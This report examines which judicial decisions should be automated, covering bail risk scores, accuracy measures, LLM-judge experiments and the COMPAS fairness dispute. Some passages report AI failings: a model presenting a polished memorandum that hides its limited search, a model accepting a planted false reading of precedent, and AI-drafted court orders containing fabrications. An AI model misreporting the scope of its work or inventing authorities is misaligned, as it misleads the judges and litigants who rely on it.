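# Which judicial decisions should be automated: accuracy, fairness, correctability and ethical criteria

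## What automating a judicial decision means

A judicial decision is a binding ruling on someone's rights or duties by a court, or by a tribunal or arbitrator acting like one. Automating it means giving a machine some or all of the work of reaching that ruling. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who headed civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls until he retired in October 2026, made automation a public question for judges. In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2025) told a conference in Durham to expect a hard-fought debate over which decisions society should let machines take and which it should never. A year later, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) called the question urgent and broadened it to include decisions that AI only informs.

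In Durham, Vos assumed that machines' decisions would become as reliable as human ones in many areas, perhaps more so. In *What a difference a year makes*, Vos (2025) said that an AI could work out personal injury damages from the published authorities in a couple of minutes, while the wait for a judge might be two years, and that nobody could really tell him why the machine should not do it. He still hesitates, mainly because a court's ruling is the last resort for the person it binds. He once said that nobody would accept a machine's ruling on emotional matters, but he now concedes that some parents might prefer one in a custody dispute, to take the emotion out of it.

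This report examines the thesis that a system's accuracy, however high, is not enough to determine which judicial decisions it should make. Judicial decisions must also be fair, open to correction and ethically acceptable, and an accurate system can fail to meet any of these requirements.

### The decisions inside a case

A small debt claim can involve several decisions. For example, a plumber sues a customer for £900 for repairing a boiler, and the customer answers that it failed again within a week and that she paid someone else £300 to fix it. Before ordering payment, the court must decide whether the plumber sued in time, whether the papers reached the customer, what they agreed, whose account of the second failure to believe, how much to take off the bill and who pays the court fee. If the customer loses and is short of money, the court may also have to set instalments. Checking a date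 is clerical work, but choosing between two accounts of the boiler's failure requires judgment.

The question "Should a machine decide debt claims?" is therefore too coarse. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, said in a 2024 discussion that a judge's work contains many sub-decisions, and that a system can affect the outcome of a case without making the final one (summarised in *Automated decision-making in courts of law*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute). In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) asked Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to examine whether a US federal agency had properly answered objections in a docket of 88,800 public comments. In 18 minutes it produced a structured memorandum with citations that a reader could check. But it had fetched only the top ten results for each search, and a judge given only the polished memorandum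 would not have known what that left out. The model's choice of searches thus limited what a judge could decide on, even though the model made no decision itself.

Courts cannot decide whether to automate each claim individually, so they need to make one choice for each decision class, meaning a group of similar decisions such as pretrial release or undisputed payment orders. Bob Tarantino, a Canadian lawyer writing in Policy Options, would consider algorithms for consumer complaints and contract disputes but not for child custody or criminal offences. He points out that legal systems already use different procedures for different kinds of dispute. Ontario relaxes the rules of evidence for small claims, and members of its Landlord and Tenant Board need no law degree. Smuha and her fellow speaker, the Toronto law professor Abdi Aidid, suggested parking tickets as a candidate, along with contract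 disputes in which both parties agree to an automated ruling.

The size of a claim is a poor way to sort cases into these classes. If the customer had never replied to the plumber's £900 claim, the case would belong with the undisputed payment orders, and there would be hardly anything left to judge.

### Four modes of automation

The mode of automation, meaning how much the machine does, is a separate choice. There are four modes, and the plumber's claim could be handled under any of them.

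In the first mode, the machine advises. It might summarise the messages between the parties, find similar cases or suggest that £600 is the right figure. The judge then decides and writes the ruling. In the second mode, the machine drafts a complete judgment for £600, with reasons, and the judge reads it, changes it if need be and signs it. The order is legally the judge's own in both modes, but in the second the judge starts from a finished answer rather than from the evidence with some help.

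In the third mode, the machine decides and the parties can appeal to a human. The order for £600 binds both sides as soon as the system issues it, unless the plumber or the customer asks a judge to review it. Whoever is unhappy with the result has to request that review, and if neither of them does, no human ever considers the claim. Vos said in Durham that he thought machine-assessed damages would be more attractive with such an appeal available. He expects courts to begin with cases where both parties agree to let a machine decide, and that agreement to become automatic once people see how much time and money it saves.

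In the fourth mode, the machine's decision is final, and no judge can reconsider the £600. Vos doubts that a machine could count as the "independent and impartial tribunal" that European human rights law guarantees, and that doubt applies most strongly to this mode.

European Union law treats these modes differently. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, which on its face covers the third and fourth modes. The EU's AI Act can also cover tools that only advise, because it classes systems that assist a judicial authority in researching facts and law as high-risk.

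A mode describes a formal arrangement, and actual practice can differ from it. A judge who signs every draft unread is formally working in the second mode but has in effect let the machine decide.

### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind is the fixed-rule program. A person writes out the rules, and the same inputs always give the same output. For the plumber's claim, one rule might reject any suit that arrives after the legal time limit, and another might add interest to an unpaid bill. At an assumed 8% a year, £900 outstanding for 200 days earns 900 × 0.08 × 200/365, or £39.45. Anyone with access to the code can trace how the figure was calculated. Turning law into code is the difficult part. Legal concepts can often be read in several ways, and as Smuha observed, whoever builds the system has to choose among them, and that person is not a judge. For example, someone must decide what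 counts as "reasonable" workmanship before a program can apply that test.

A risk score is a statistical estimate of the chance of a future event, such as a missed court date or a new arrest. Its developers collect past cases with known outcomes, choose some features of each, and give each feature a weight so that the estimates match the outcomes as closely as possible. A common form is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, the x's are the features and the b's are the weights. In the boiler case, the x's might be the customer's income and her record of late payments, and p the chance that she will miss an instalment. If p is 0.2 and the score is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 people with that score will miss one. Data on past debtors cannot settle whether a 20% risk is low enough to allow instalments, and the score does not help establish what went wrong with the boiler.

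Large language models are the newest kind. Developers train them on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to follow instructions. Such a model can read both sides' papers and write a reasoned judgment without ever having been given a rule about boilers. Ho and Martin report that the best model now scores nearly 89% on LegalBench, a broad set of legal reasoning tasks, and that in a blinded study contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of fellow professors in about three-quarters of comparisons. They also found that when they put an incorrect reading of a precedent into a question, the model accepted it and based its argument on it, which is a weakness in an adversarial setting. Vos noted another weakness, which is that in experiments machines have produced equally compelling reasons for and against the same result across a range of case types.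 If a model can argue as well for £900 as for £600, the quality of its reasons is weak evidence that £600 is correct.

Most of the judicial use of AI on record in late 2026 falls in the first two modes. Ho and Martin cite a 2026 survey of 112 US federal judges in which more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. About 20% formally prohibited AI in their chambers, and nearly a quarter had no official policy. In July 2025, the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance that cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI. Even so, two federal judges acknowledged that their chambers had used AI in drafting orders that turned out to contain fabrications. Other countries have gone further. Vos describes extensive use of AI to inform judges in China, Brazil and Argentina, and says that Chinese judges routinely use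 it in sentencing. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing its own language model for sentencing, at a cost of more than $7 million.

### Six rules of fair procedure

Six rules from the psychologist Gerald Leventhal are a useful starting point for what a decision needs besides accuracy. He set them out in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (1980), which concerns how groups, from small teams to whole societies, allocate rewards, punishments and resources. The rules also apply to courts with little difficulty. The definitions below follow the summary by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who in 1988 tested the rules on people's dealings with the law.

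| Rule | What it requires | In the plumber's claim | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar treatment and outcomes across people and over time | Another customer with the same evidence gets the same deduction | Fairness |
| Bias suppression | A procedure that keeps out favouritism and other external biases | The customer's accent or address does not move the figure | Fairness |
| Representativeness | A part in the process for those whom the decision affects | Both sides give their account before the ruling | Fairness |
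| Accuracy | Decisions of objectively high quality | The court gets it right about whether the repair failed | Accuracy |
| Correctability | Opportunities to correct unfair or inaccurate decisions | A message that the court overlooked can reopen the ruling | Correctability |
| Ethicality | A process in line with general standards of fairness and morality | Nobody tricks the customer into admitting the debt | Ethicality |

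The last column sorts the six rules into four requirements. Consistency, bias suppression and representativeness fall under fairness because each concerns how a procedure treats the people who come before it. Correctability is better measured by the chance that someone will find a wrong decision and put it right, both for the person affected and for later cases, than by whether "opportunities" for correction exist, since an appeal is no use if nobody knows how to make one.

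Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* used telephone interviews from the spring of 1984 with 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts to examine which features of an encounter predicted how fair people thought the procedure was. Fewer than a quarter had been to court. The strongest predictor was how hard the authorities had seemed to try to be fair, with a standardised weight of 0.30, where zero would mean no independent effect. Next were honesty (0.23), ethicality, measured as politeness and concern for people's rights (0.21), the chance to put one's case (0.17), the quality of the decision (0.17) and correctability (0.14). People who had been to court gave more weight to decision quality, bias and correctability than those who had met only the police. Once Tyler had taken judgments of fairness into account, the favourability of people's outcomes and treatment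 explained only about another 1% of the variation in their satisfaction and their views of the authorities.

Consistency had no significant effect, which puzzled Tyler because earlier studies had found it to be the main criterion. One explanation he offers is that people seldom know enough about other cases to make the comparison. Tarantino expects judicial AI to be more consistent than human judges, and he is probably right, but if Tyler's explanation is right, the plumber and the customer would be unable to notice. The feature that counted most in Chicago, an official's visible effort to be fair, has no obvious counterpart in a program. However, Tyler's data are correlational, as he acknowledges, and his respondents were judging human officials, so the data may tell us little about how a litigant would judge a machine.

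Findings of this kind show what people regard as fair, which may differ from what is fair. The handbook chapter *Organizational Justice* describes Leventhal's claim as one about when people would view a procedure as fair. A courteous judge who ignores half the evidence may leave everyone content, and a program with a hidden bias against tenants may draw no complaints from tenants who cannot see it, but that does not make either procedure fair. The surveys do give courts a practical reason to take the six rules seriously, because people who think a procedure unfair think less of the court that used it. Whether a rule ought to constrain a court is a moral and legal question, and each of the four requirements needs its own argument. Even accuracy needs one, though nobody wants wrong rulings, because judicial decisions do not always have a single right answer, as Vos reminded his Durham audience.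 Where they do not, it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to be accurate.

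## What predictive accuracy measures

Predictive accuracy is how often, or how closely, a system's output matches what its developers want it to predict. In court, that may be an event, such as whether a defendant will return for trial, the decision a human judge would make on the same file, or the legally correct answer, which a judge can miss. People use "accuracy" for all three, and often cite evidence for one in support of another.

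A bail hearing shows that predicting a judge's decision, predicting a defendant's behaviour and reaching the legally correct ruling are different things. Judges in New York City decide whether to detain or release people by predicting whether they would fail to appear in court (Rambachan and Ludwig, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, 2024). Suppose that this is the only risk the law lets a judge consider, and that a man with a steady job and no missed court dates faces an alarming charge. He would come back if released, so the law requires his release, but the charge frightens the judge, who would jail him. A system that outputs "jail" has predicted the judge's decision perfectly but is wrong about both the man's behaviour and the law. Predicting a defendant's behaviour correctly doesn't guarantee a legally correct ruling either. If a statute forbids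 detention for petty offences, the judge must release a shoplifter even if a system can predict with certainty that she will abscond.

Judges can also be easy to predict because they consider less than they claim to. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, describes a 1975 study of judges who said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A program that copied that recommendation would have predicted their decisions very well. In a later experiment, a rule using only two factors best accounted for three-quarters of the participants' bail decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) also looks for simple rules behind judges' bail decisions, but expressly leaves aside whether algorithms should replace judges. That is sensible, because a system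 that imitates judges well will also imitate their faults. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) objects even to a system that could predict a good judge, because its predictions would come from correlations among patterns in legal texts.

### Base rates and thresholds

Predictions of events are the easiest to check, since a defendant either appears in court or does not. But the share of correct predictions is a poor measure. If only 5% of defendants reoffend, a program that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time but is useless because it identifies none of those who reoffend.

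Suppose 50 of 1,000 defendants would reoffend, and a court uses an invented risk score that is informative but far from perfect. The table shows the results when the court flags nobody, the 100 defendants with the highest scores, or the top 300.

| Policy | Flagged people who would reoffend (of 50) | Flagged people who would not (of 950) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
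| Flag the top 100 | 15 | 85 | 88.0% |
| Flag the top 300 | 29 | 271 | 70.8% |

Of the 100 people the score ranks as most likely to reoffend, 15 would do so, compared with about five of 100 people picked at random. The score is therefore informative, but flagging those 100 people produces fewer correct predictions than assuming that no one will reoffend, because 85 of them would not.

In the second row, the 85 people the court flags needlessly are false positives, and the 35 reoffenders it misses are false negatives. Lowering the threshold, the score at which the court treats someone as high-risk, reduces false negatives but adds false positives. How far to lower it depends on how bad each error is. Let J be the harm of jailing someone who would not have reoffended, M the harm of releasing someone who does, and p the estimated chance of reoffending. If those are the only harms that count,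 jailing does less expected harm than release when (1 − p) × J < p × M, or equivalently when p > J/(J + M). The threshold is therefore 50% if the harms are equal, 80% if needless jailing is four times as bad as a missed offence, and 20% if a missed offence is four times as bad as needless jailing.

Data on past defendants cannot supply J and M. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore treat the choice of threshold as a normative matter and point out that a strict judge and a lenient one may prefer different errors. The two could agree on every defendant's risk and still disagree about whom to jail. A developer who sets the line between "medium" and "high" risk before releasing a tool takes a position in that disagreement, possibly without anyone noticing.

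### AUC and calibration

Researchers use the area under the curve, or AUC, to compare scores without choosing a threshold. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) explains that they plot the share of actual positives the score catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags at each possible threshold, then measure the area under the resulting curve. An AUC of 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. For a score that predicts reoffending, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend.

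Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect AUC figures from three earlier reviews. Six pretrial instruments scored between 0.64 and 0.73. Nine instruments that courts use in sentencing scored between 0.42, which is worse than guessing, and 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the range for these nine was 0.57 to 0.75. An older analysis of 68 studies from thirteen countries found averages of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

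These numbers are respectable but modest. The invented score in the table has an AUC of about 0.66, estimated by joining its two thresholds with straight lines. If a court used a tool of about that quality to predict an outcome that occurs in 5% of cases, it would wrongly flag 85 people for every 15 it flagged correctly. The share of correct flags rises when the outcome is more common, as missed court dates often are.

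Most of the tools behind these figures are simpler than the word "AI" suggests. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American pretrial instrument, adds up points for nine factors. Its weights seem to be logistic regression coefficients rounded to whole numbers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The evidence that such systems are more accurate than older methods is mixed, and they suggest that a short list of facts such as age, criminal record and pending charges may contain few complex patterns for a more advanced method to find.

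AUC measures only ranking, so a score can rank people well and still give misleading probabilities. Halving every estimate leaves the AUC unchanged, but a defendant with a true risk of 40% would then appear to have a risk of 20%. Calibration measures how closely estimated risks match actual rates, so checking it would reveal this error. A score that gave every defendant the average risk would be well calibrated but would not help a judge decide whom to release. Very few validation studies report calibration, which is a serious gap because a threshold calculated from J and M makes sense only for calibrated estimates. Errors may also affect some groups more than others, which an overall figure hides.

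A score can also accurately predict the wrong outcome. Validation studies usually count new arrests or convictions, but the police never learn of many crimes, and arrests depend partly on where the police are. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies this problem using records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Nobody observes offending directly, so the researchers had to simulate it to test how well models trained on rearrest predict it. Missed court dates are a better target in this respect because the court records them.

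### The missing outcomes of jailed defendants

Even perfect records can include an outcome only for people who had the chance to produce one. Nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned for trial if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because earlier decisions determined which cases have a recorded outcome. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve.

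Using the results of similar released defendants to estimate what jailed defendants would have done can produce large errors. Suppose that 100 people look identical in the records, and that judges release 60 of them, of whom 12 (20%) miss court. Applying the same rate to the 40 in jail gives another eight. But the judges may have jailed those 40 because of something that the records omit, such as a remark in court about leaving the state. If half of them would have missed court, the true rate for the whole group is 32%, and a model trained on the released defendants would underestimate it by more than a third. The judges might equally have been reacting to something irrelevant, in which case 20% is about right, and nobody could tell from the records which was true.

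*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that people may also stay in jail because they cannot raise bail, so poverty as well as perceived danger determines whose outcomes go unrecorded. Anyone who trains a system on such data must either drop the jailed defendants or make assumptions about what they would have done if released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) therefore treats these defendants' labels as indeterminate.

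### The New York bail simulation

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made the best-known attempt to get round the problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a model on New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013, using a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They then made use of the fact that the courts assign cases roughly at random to judges, some of whom are more lenient than others.

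Suppose that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Because cases are assigned randomly, their caseloads are alike on average. The researcher can take the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and treat the ten whom the algorithm rates riskiest as jailed. The other 80 were in fact released, so their outcomes are on record. Comparing their missed court dates with those of the strict judge's 80 shows whether the algorithm or the strict judge chose better, without guessing what jailed defendants would have done. The method doesn't work for defendants whom even lenient judges detain. For them, Kleinberg and colleagues had to simulate results under different assumptions about what the judges had seen.

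In one policy simulation, using an algorithm to decide whom to release reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. A city could trade some of one reduction for more of the other, but could not have both in full. "Crime" here mostly means failure to appear in court. Violent crime also fell in the simulation, which partly answers the concern that judges were pursuing something more important than attendance.

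According to the summary by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed additional people from all levels of predicted risk, not just the next-riskiest defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions. Its predictions were imperfect, but where they differed from the judges' rulings they were improvements, and the model did better at reducing crime than the judges did. This is probably because a model of a judge's habits leaves out the inconsistency from one day to the next.

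Later work supports a narrower version of the result. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as Courthouse News reported in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Replacing judges' decisions where those mistakes occur was clearly better than leaving every decision to the judges, but whether it was better to replace all their decisions depended on how one weighs jail against misconduct.

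Results for a tool in actual use are less favourable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a 2025 analysis by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues in which the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations had a higher misclassification rate than unaided judges and would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. This is compatible with the New York simulation, because the assessment is a nine-factor checklist and the simulation used a custom-built model, which is a very different predictor. The simulation's 41.9% figure is therefore not evidence for other products a county might buy. Whether judges would follow a better predictor is a separate question.

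*Triage Score* (2026) used a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in which the researchers could see all the information available to the judge at the time. This makes comparisons between similar jailed and released defendants much more plausible.

### Two experiments on legal correctness

When a system is meant to give the legally correct answer, no later event shows whether it did. Someone has to determine the correct answer in advance, which controlled experiments make possible. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran have run two such experiments. Both repeated earlier experiments on US federal judges, using a language model in place of the judges.

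The first experiment in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2026), released in January 2025, used an appeal based on a real war-crimes case. A military commander had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who ran the original experiment, had varied whether the precedent in the file supported upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the defendant was a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. Thirty-one judges and 91 law students had decided the case. Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions, giving it summaries of the longest documents because the full text exceeded its limit.

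GPT-4o responded to the precedent and showed no significant response to the defendant's character, while the judges did the reverse. Where the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, but only about 40% of the judges did. The students resembled GPT-4o. When the precedent pointed to reversal, however, GPT-4o still upheld roughly three-quarters of convictions, a rate about 22 percentage points lower than when the precedent supported conviction. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming, perhaps because most real appeals fail. The precedent was only persuasive, so a judge who declined to follow it broke no rule.

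The same model, GPT-4o, was poor at predicting judges' decisions. It estimated that 18 of 25 federal judges (72%) would uphold the conviction in three versions of the case, and 17 (68%) in the fourth. The real judges' rate had ranged from about 40% in one version to 100% in another. Telling the model that judges are influenced by sympathy did not improve its predictions. GPT-4o was thus better at following the law than at predicting what judges would do.

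*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses, for its second experiment, one designed by Daniel Klerman and Spamann. A woman is severely injured in a car that her friend is driving, and a court puts her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law would cap that sum at $250,000, and Nebraska law would not. The only question is which state's law applies. If the suit is in Wyoming, a firm rule selects the state where the accident happened. If it is in South Dakota, a looser standard selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived. They also varied the place of the accident and which party deserved more sympathy, making eight versions.

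The 61 federal judges chose the legally correct state's law 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or GPT-5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and other models ranged from 92% down to 50%. GPT-4.1, one of two models that scored 50%, always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule, apparently because it always applied the law of the parties' home state. Its overall score was close to the judges', but resulted from consistently misapplying one idea.

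Posner and Saran checked whether GPT-5 might have seen the answers in training. It could not identify the study the materials came from, and several times it confidently misattributed them to the law professor Cass Sunstein. They also concede that 200 runs of one model are more like 200 answers from one person than a panel of 200 judges.

### From correct answers to better judging

The experiment counts a decision as correct if it matches the answer Klerman and Spamann chose, and Posner and Saran themselves doubt half of those answers. This is the first reason not to conclude that GPT-5 is a better judge than the 61 humans. Under South Dakota's standard, a court considers where the injury and the conduct took place as well as where the parties live, and the parties' common home is only "likely" to matter most. One judge chose Kansas because the parties had rented the car there and the plaintiff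 had been treated there. The experiment counts that choice as an error, although the judge's argument for it is respectable.

Excluding the South Dakota versions narrows the gap between GPT-5 and the judges but doesn't close it. If each version counts equally, the published results give the judges an average of about 77% correct on the four Wyoming versions and about 45% on the four South Dakota versions. GPT-5's lead was therefore about 23 points under Wyoming's clear rule and 55 points under South Dakota's looser standard. These averages are rough because the groups of judges were small and unequal in size, but some judges did get a clear rule wrong. They had 50 minutes and no clerks, which partly excuses their errors.

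The task was also narrow. Another judge had already found the facts, both sides had filed competent briefs, the file contained every authority they cited, and there were two possible answers. In the plumber's claim from the previous section, the judge mainly has to decide whom to believe about the boiler. A perfect score on the choice between Kansas and Nebraska is little evidence that a system could do this well.

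A model's consistency does not show that it is right, either. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five leading models whether someone should break a contract when a better opportunity comes along and damages would fully compensate the other side. Lawyers have long disagreed about this. GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Each was highly consistent, but at most one of them can be correct. The models were advising a party rather than ruling on a case, but a court that used either one to decide contract disputes might well be adopting its position on the question.

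In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran resist the conclusion that the machine judges better. They argue that if it did, law students would also be better judges than professionals, since the students decided the war-crimes appeal much as the machine did. Posner asked an audience in April 2026, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). Their argument seems weaker than they think. Students may be worse than judges at most of the job and still better at applying a precedent without regard to the defendant's manners. The argument works only if the judges' departures from precedent were good ones, which needs to be shown.

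Posner and Saran's more serious defense of the judges rests on legal realism, which holds that judges do, and perhaps should, let morality and policy influence how they apply rules. In the car accident case, the judges seem to have disliked the Kansas cap. They applied it in 31% of cases when the law called for it in 46%, and they avoided it more under South Dakota's flexible standard than under Wyoming's firm rule. Many judges in real courts share that dislike. Posner and Saran count fourteen state supreme courts that have struck down such caps as unconstitutional, including Kansas's in 2019, a year or two after the 61 judges took part. On this view, a machine that always applied the cap would follow the law but miss that the legal system was still working out whether such caps should stand. They make a similar point about bail in New York, where judges partly defeated a statute by considering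 the seriousness of the charge. A formalist would call that disobedience, but Posner and Saran allow that it might be a normal way for judges to keep a statute from producing results the public would not accept.

The published percentages only partly support this defence. If the judges departed from the designers' answer in 48% of cases and applied the cap 15 points less often than the law required, then in about a third of their departures they must have capped damages that the answer key left uncapped. Concern for an injured woman cannot explain those decisions. Some may be fair readings of South Dakota's standard, like that of the judge who chose Kansas for its many connections to the case. Others were probably mistakes, and the most common mistake that Posner and Saran identify is misidentifying the state where the plaintiff lived.

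## Fairness between groups and to the individual

A court that rarely makes mistakes can still be unfair if its few errors fall mostly on one group, or if it never listens to the people it rules against. Fairness in judicial decisions includes four things that a court can't always achieve together: treating like cases alike, spreading errors fairly between groups, judging the individual rather than the category, and giving people a real hearing.

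### Treating like cases alike

Consistency is probably the strongest argument for automation. Studies of asylum and immigration cases reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found extreme differences between judges who were randomly assigned cases, so an applicant's outcome could depend on which judge heard the case. Other research suggests that judges sometimes commit the gambler's fallacy, in which ruling one way makes them more likely to rule the other way in the next case, regardless of its merits. Risk scores avoid both problems because two people with the same recorded features always get the same score.

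But a bad rule can be applied consistently. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, uses Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's distinction between two kinds of arbitrariness, applying a rule haphazardly and having no good reason for the rule. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is arbitrary only in the second way. GPT-4.1 made the same kind of mistake in the car accident experiment.

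It may also be unclear which cases are alike. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that many American courts use. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), by the news organisation ProPublica, reports that 61.2% of the men whom COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women. A court that treats a man and a woman with the same rating alike therefore treats the woman as more dangerous than she probably is, but correcting for this makes her treatment depend on her sex. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, offered a separate test for women, but the Florida county that ProPublica studied did not use it.

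### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica is better known for what it found about race. It obtained the COMPAS scores that Broward County, Florida, had given defendants in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. COMPAS rates people from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire, and race is not an input. ProPublica treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The two-year requirement left 7,214 people with a long enough record to check.

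Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants low-risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

Northpointe, which now trades as Equivant, replied that these were the wrong statistics. A judge who sees a high score does not yet know whether the defendant will reoffend and needs to know how likely that is. Reoffending rates among flagged defendants were similar, at 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* maintains that its scales are "equally accurate for blacks and whites".

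ProPublica and Northpointe divided the same number of wrongly flagged defendants by different totals. COMPAS flagged 805 black defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica divided them by all 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, which gave 45%, while Northpointe divided them by all 2,174 black defendants whom COMPAS flagged, which gave 37%. For white defendants, ProPublica's method gave 23% and Northpointe's gave 41%. By Northpointe's measure, a flag was slightly more likely to be wrong for a white defendant.

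Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year samples. This inflated the reoffending rates but did not change the disputed figures of 45% and 23%.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, satisfying Northpointe's measure makes it impossible to satisfy ProPublica's in full. Her argument rests on an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into high and low risk:

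FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, so 1 − FNR is the tool's detection rate. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is p × (1 − FNR) × N × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people who will not reoffend gives the FPR.

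Suppose a tool works equally well, in Northpointe's sense, for two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, it flags 70% of those who would reoffend, and 70% of the people it flags would reoffend. "Harmless" here means only that a person would not reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Harmless | 500 | 700 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Harmless people flagged | 150 | 90 |
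| Share of flags that are right (PPV) | 70% | 70% |
| Share of harmless people flagged (FPR) | 30% | 12.9% |

The identity gives the same results, 1 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.30 for group A and 3/7 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.129 for group B. A harmless member of group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged, although the tool is no less reliable for that group. If every flag added a year in custody, harmless people in group A would be held about two months longer, on average, than those in group B.

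A designer could close this gap only by creating one in detection rates. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 12.9% while keeping 70% of its flags correct would cut the share of its reoffenders that the tool detects from 70% to 30%, so it would miss 350 of the 500. Chouldechova found a similar result in the Broward data, where equalising false positive rates in this way would have meant missing about 70% of black reoffenders.

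Alternatively, the designer could let flags be right more often in one group than in the other. If the tool flagged 70% of reoffenders and 20% of harmless people in both groups, its flags would be right 78% of the time in group A and 60% in group B. Setting a different threshold for each group is one way to move towards this. Two defendants with the same score might then get different rulings because of their race, which is hard to reconcile with treating like cases alike. Chouldechova nevertheless thinks giving up equal PPVs may sometimes be the best choice.

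Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that needs no threshold. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who will reoffend have the same average score in each group, and people who will not reoffend also have the same average score in each group. Scores can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges too.

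The COMPAS figures therefore do not show that the tool is less fair than the judges it advises. A judge whose predictions were equally reliable for both groups would also produce unequal error rates. Only a direct comparison can show which is fairer, and the comparisons that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review have mixed results. In laboratory studies, human predictions were sometimes as fair as the algorithm's and sometimes less fair. In the New York bail simulation, the algorithm could reduce both jailing and racial disparities at the same time. In Virginia, where judges could depart from a sentencing tool's advice, their departures tended to mean longer sentences for black defendants.

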